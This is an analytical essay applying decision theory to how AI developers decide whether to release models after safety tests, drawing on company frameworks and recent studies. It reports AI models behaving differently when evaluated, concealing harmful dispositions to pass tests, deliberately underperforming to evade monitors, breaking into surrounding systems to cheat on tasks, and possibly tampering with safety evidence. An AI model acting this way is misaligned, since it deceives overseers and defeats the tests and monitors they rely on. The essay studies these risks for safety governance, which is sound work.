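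Studies have found that models can behave differently when tested, though not always in the same direction. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as tentative, in which one recent model took shortcuts much less often when told that it was in a benchmark, while its predecessor's behaviour hardly changed. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. *A Calibrated Instrument for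 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

If safe systems do worse in tests, the true-pass rate falls. If it fell from 90% to 60%, the largest regret from limited release after a pass would rise from 4.6 to 6.4, which is still low enough for the test to be useful. If harmful systems do better in tests, the false-pass rate rises, and the test can become worthless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

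Whether the regret form ignores the test in the example depends on whether the developer lists concealment as a possibility. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that intelligence enters a decision through this kind of judgement. Their main subject is whether AI will outdo people at handling missing data, but their account of decision theory applies here too. They ask for a realistic list of states, and do not rank the Bayesian rule, the payoff form or the regret form above the others. They describe two ways to get the list wrong. A person can rule out possibilities without good grounds, which they call "incredible certitude", or admit so many that credible information no longer counts, which they call nihilism.

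By that standard, a developer could not leave concealment off the list just because no test had revealed it. After listing it, the developer could put an upper bound on its probability, if evidence supported one, or look for a different kind of test. A new test would have to detect more than half of the concealed systems to justify limited release after a pass, and more than 95% to justify full release.

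### Learning from a limited release

The developer could also treat limited release as a test. Suppose it runs a supervised trial for the first tenth of the system's useful life, then stops if harm has appeared and otherwise moves to full release. If harm builds up steadily, a harmful system does 2 units of damage during the trial, and a safe system forgoes 0.4 of its benefit. If the trial always exposes harmful systems, including those that would have passed the original test by concealing themselves, the largest regret is 2, less than half the 4.6 from that test.

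If the trial sometimes misses harmful systems, moving to full release beats withholding only if the trial catches more than 91% of them. The threshold for staying with limited release is 56%. A developer who uses the payoff form would not run the trial, because the trial itself does some damage if the system is harmful. The trial also fails if a harmful system can do all its damage on the first day, or behaves well until supervision ends.

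*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a gradual approach of this kind. It studies limits on how widely a firm may use a new technology, and proposes that a regulator loosen them as it becomes more optimistic about safety and tighten them as it becomes less optimistic. Where harms come as rare disasters, each period without one makes the regulator more optimistic. This inference is sound only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster by then, so if an AI system can delay causing harm, a trial without a disaster should change the regulator's opinion very little.

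Economic models disagree about how fast to adopt a new technology, mainly because they differ on whether waiting provides information or only delays it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contrasts work by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which society adopts a technology gradually as it learns about the risks over time, with work by Gans, in which people learn from adoption itself and generally do better to adopt faster.

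A limited release can also be useful even if the developer learns nothing from it, as long as it limits harm enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then scaling the total by how much access attackers would have. Under the paper's central assumptions, keeping the added harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year would require access controls that cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative and do not say that any existing controls are that effective.

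In the example, limited release cuts the harm only to 20%. If it cut the harm to 1.5% and kept the same benefit, its largest regret without a test would be 4. A developer using the regret form would choose limited release whatever the test showed, because releasing only after a pass has a largest regret of 4.6. Limited release would also protect against concealed harm. Strong enough access controls could therefore replace the test for this developer, although a developer using the payoff form would still withhold the system.

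### Setting a safety budget by regret

Gan's paper applies the regret form to the earlier decision of how a laboratory should divide its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the reference scenario, these uses take 50%, 5% and 45%, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control over an 18-month period of rapid progress, which is at the upper end of the range the paper considers.

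A regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which differ in several ways, including how productive the research is, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether danger continues after the period ends. The regret of a set of shares is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be under the best set for someone who knew which possibility was true. Gan searches a grid of 11,804 combinations, excluding those that delay progress by more than a year or reduce customers' service by more than a set amount.

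If that amount is 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the period, safety research gets 14.5% of computing power under the regret form, and the whole increase comes from the customers' share. The largest regret is 5.90 percentage points. These figures assume that customers can use the computing power that capability research frees when the period ends. If they can't, safety research gets 14.0%, the increase comes from capability research's share instead, and the largest regret is 4.86 percentage points.

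Nearly all of this regret comes from not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability research. Learning that for free and with certainty would reduce the 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research was unproductive would leave the figure unchanged. So in this model, a regulator using the regret form should first investigate whether safety research speeds up capability research.

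A rule can have a small regret and still leave a large risk. If danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the 14.5% rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero to two decimal places because no permitted alternative on the grid does noticeably better. To the precision of Gan's figures, the payoff form would therefore allow the same shares. Manski notes that the two forms agree only in special cases, and this is one of them. Even so, a regulator using the payoff form would see no value in learning about the spillover, since no answer could improve the worst possibility.

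### Should a developer withhold a system that has passed?

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research should concentrate on worst cases. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but in safety research the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Many possible harms are irreversible, and nobody can ethically test a system until it causes one. Navaie therefore places the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe, and wants them to provide more evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

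This is closer to the regret form, although it sounds like the payoff form. Under the regret form, the required false-pass rate falls in the same way as harm increases. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. Under the payoff form, that would be a reason never to release one. Navaie instead proposes standards for documenting and independently checking safety claims, but does not treat meeting them as proof of safety.

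Navaie argues that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is correct, but a pass usually still lowers the total chance that the system is harmful. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being harmful in a way the test usually catches, and a 10% chance of being harmful and concealing it. After a pass, the chance of concealed harm rises to 12%, but the total chance of harm falls from 20% to about 13%. A pass would raise the total only if more than eight in nine harmful systems concealed the harm.

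A second reason to withhold the system is that the developer may not know how good its test is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that decision makers must also understand why the evidence supports release, and that the rigour they need rises steeply with the stakes. The example assumed a false-pass rate of 10%, but a developer that cannot explain why its system passed has little basis for estimating that rate.

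The usual reply is that withholding a system has drawbacks too, as Bostrom argues. It is also fair to ask critics what test result would change their minds. The objection that the test could be wrong applies equally to every later system and every better test. If critics object instead that the test's false-pass rate is too high for the harm at stake, they can say what rate would be low enough, and the developer can try to achieve it. The two sides could agree on the standard before the test, as Peter and Paul did with their sample of ballots.

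Irreversibility is a better argument for delay than for permanent refusal, because a developer can release a system later but may be unable to undo a release. Suppose that, after a pass, the developer can run a second test with the same pass rates and independent errors. If the developer fully releases the system only after two passes, the false-pass rate is 1% and the largest regret is 1.9, before counting the loss from waiting. Under the regret form, that plan beats immediate limited release as long as the loss from waiting is less than about a third of the benefit of a safe system. But if the second test makes the same errors as the first, the developer gains nothing by waiting for it.

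## How do AI developers use evaluation results when they decide on release?

Real developers have at best rough estimates of the payoffs and test pass rates that the developer in the release example knew. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work from safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards the company will apply if the model has them. These companies therefore use test results first to choose safeguards, and company officials then judge whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

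The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for Californian and European law.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Four thresholds: known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, new kinds, sabotage by AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
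| If a result is inconclusive | Two thresholds apply once certain dangers are plausible | Has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out | Applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
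| What would stop a release | No fixed result; officials judge whether the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards that leave too much risk | The lack of an approved safety case |

### What the frameworks commit each company to

Anthropic accounts for uncertainty in how it defines its thresholds. A model meets the sabotage threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. One way to meet the research threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. No single test can settle whether a model meets these thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one, and it asks for strong arguments instead of scores.

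Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments, however, depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations, it aims to follow them too. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk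 is contained. In cases these commitments do not cover, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on the test results. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and for a model rated Critical it must have them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more tests. It then makes a similar judgment about the safeguards. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

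Google DeepMind's process is harder to describe from outside. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case for it. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

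### A danger that OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI applied safeguards to a model before it knew whether the model needed them. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards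 were in place.

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". It handles alarms during training in a similar way, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity.

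OpenAI must use "rule out" to mean something closer to "make unlikely enough", though it does not say how unlikely that is. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" matches the payoff form, which would require a test that no dangerous model can pass. OpenAI doesn't believe it has one. It regards any test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw those abilities out. On a literal reading, it would therefore have to treat every model as Critical, yet it rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

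A Bayesian can also respond to an inconclusive result with more caution. A result that is equally likely from a harmful and a safe system doesn't change the estimated chance of harm. With the payoffs in the release example, a Bayesian who started at 10% would stay at 10% and choose limited release, even though the system was probably safe. A developer using the payoff form would withhold the system. One using the regret form would also withhold it, unless the limits on release prevented more than 90% of the harm. OpenAI's reaction in August is therefore compatible with all three rules, and its decision in September is better evidence of which one it followed.

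### Releasing a model after a Critical rating

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

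OpenAI released Astra two days later. The highest rating on OpenAI's scale did not stop the release, because the rating only determines which safeguards a model needs. Only the results of the safeguard tests could have stopped it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

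When OpenAI announced the release, it did not say what refusal rate would have made it wait longer. A rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself, because if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. However, the 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors to catch what the model lets through. For some other tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt an attacker makes.

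Once a developer knows that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the two relevant states are that the safeguards hold or that they fail. Suppose releasing the model is worth 6 if they hold and −100 if they fail, and withholding it is worth 0. A Bayesian developer releases the model if the chance of failure is below about 5.7%. A developer using the regret form of minimax releases it after the safeguards pass a test, provided that fewer than 6% of inadequate safeguards would pass. A developer using the payoff form never releases it, because inadequate safeguards have some chance of passing any real test.

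On these payoffs, OpenAI did not follow the payoff form. The conclusion could change if withholding the model were also dangerous. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so withholding Astra could leave those flaws unfixed. But the payoff form would favor release only if the harm from unfixed flaws were at least as bad as the harm from failed safeguards, and OpenAI does not claim that.

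The 2025 framework had a stricter rule for Critical models, which required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, and that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

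OpenAI did slow down in the meantime. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and kept many other uses of Astra on hold until they met the new security standard. This was partly because of an accident during an earlier hacking evaluation, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. Astra was not involved, but the incident was evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, and it changed the company's plans before anyone had confirmed how dangerous Astra was.

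### What would have changed Anthropic's decisions?

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Hacking isn't one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy, so under that policy no particular test result would have required Anthropic to impose or lift the restriction. Since the two models had similar abilities, the new safeguards probably did more to make the June release possible than any new result about what the model could do.

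The thresholds for weapons did apply to two later models. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached this threshold. The July policy requires such models to have at least the protections Anthropic already uses, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and checks on who may bypass those classifiers.

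The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. If Anthropic had decided otherwise, the July policy would have required it to provide equally strong protections for a wider range of uses and to work with policy makers on detecting such threats early, but not to withhold the model.

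Going by the policy's wording, a different result in either case would have changed the required safeguards but not necessarily the decision to release. Anthropic's officials could still have withheld either model, since they must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. But they base that judgment on everything they know about a model, and nobody outside the company can say which score would have changed it.

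### A safety case with no clear link to a release

Outsiders may learn little about such a judgment, as with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without publishing a safety report, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' abilities and risks. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming".

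Google DeepMind later published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests on substitute tasks showed that Gemini did not have enough of both.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the company for publishing the case and for explaining its reasoning more clearly than most developers do. But they could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. If Google would have released the model whatever the tests showed, the case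 had no value for that decision, however useful it was as research.

They also found that the case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They objected mainly to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Neither failure required concealment. If a model can do severe harm without stealth, a test showing that it lacks stealth does not show that it is safe.

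Two of the reviewers tried to measure how strongly the test results supported the argument. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, just as a Bayesian compares true-pass and false-pass rates. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful. Even with a detailed public safety case, experienced reviewers could not easily supply the numbers a Bayesian developer would need.

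### Which rule do these practices resemble?

The companies' documents seldom state a decision rule, so matching their practices to any of the three rules requires interpretation. The payoff form fits worst, because all three companies release models after tests they know to be fallible, and a strict follower of that rule could seldom do so.

Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, an approach closest to the Bayesian rule, though its policy does not require probabilities. OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm when it judges how much risk remains. In this respect, both companies are close to ordinary safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. The standards still leave each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable.

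OpenAI's order of steps also resembles Hodges and Lehmann's compromise, in which a person first excludes any strategy that could do too much damage and then picks the best of the rest. OpenAI first checks whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. If they don't, it does not release the model, however useful the model might be. Unlike Hodges and Lehmann's limit, which applies to every listed state, OpenAI's allows for probability, so a very unlikely failure need not block a release.

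OpenAI's rule for models that might deliberately do badly in tests works like the payoff form with an upper bound. Its framework tells staff either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. With that bound, they would plan for the worst case within a range that the evidence supports, as the ladder's owner did when they could say the chance of a defect was at most 20%.

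Minimax regret fits best where companies take account of their competitors. Suppose that in the bad state a rival's model will do 100 units of harm whatever a developer does, and that releasing the developer's own model would add 5.

| Payoff | Models of this kind are harmful | Models of this kind are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −105 | 10 |
| Withhold | −100 | 0 |

The largest regret is 5 for releasing and 10 for withholding, so a developer using the regret form releases its model without testing it. The harm from the rival doesn't affect these regrets because the developer cannot change it. A Bayesian would release the model if the chance of harm were below two thirds. Under the payoff form, the developer still withholds the model, because the worst payoff is −100 for withholding and −105 for releasing.

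This kind of reasoning could excuse almost any release if every developer used it, since each could point to the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited its use. If the reasoning plays a major role in a decision at Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

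### How much can the tests show?

A test that can only rule out danger becomes less useful as models improve. If harmful systems never get low scores, a low score proves that a system is safe. With the payoffs in the release example, such a test would be worth 4 to a Bayesian who puts the chance of harm at 20%, if 60% of safe systems got low scores. If only 2% did, it would be worth about 0.06, because almost every result would be inconclusive. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that some tests are approaching this point. A company can write harder tests, as OpenAI did, or apply the same safeguards to every new model and focus on testing those safeguards.

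When monitors flag one model less often than another, the developer can't interpret the difference without knowing how many cases the monitors miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged serious misbehavior by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could deliberately do poor work without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. The number of flags would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved just as often and the monitors had caught half as large a share of it. OpenAI has some evidence against this explanation, such as a test in which Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, and says that its concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model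 to avoid detection.

Developers acknowledge many of the limits of their evaluations. OpenAI revised its system card six days after the release to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can keep showing its models will not commit sabotage, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, assessors will have to consider that the systems may have tampered with the evidence. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company has also conceded that its earlier thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected.

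Critics are more concerned about dangers that the companies do not test for. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that people have already named and can measure. The survey of open problems finds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. In decision theory terms, the critics' complaint is that the list of states is incomplete, and it applies whichever of the three rules a developer follows.

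Barrett and colleagues worry that a well-organized safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because officials increasingly decide under time pressure, using documents that AI systems helped to write. They propose that the person responsible for a release should have to explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they do not understand. They have tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested it with real decision makers.

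Developers could make a simpler improvement by saying in advance what would change their minds. The reviewers of the Gemini case recommended that a safety case specify what observed behavior would make it invalid, particularly because developers are working to give their models some of the abilities that the models must lack for the case to hold. OpenAI comes close to this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits it to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. If OpenAI published those conditions before each release, outsiders could check whether any test result could have stopped the release.
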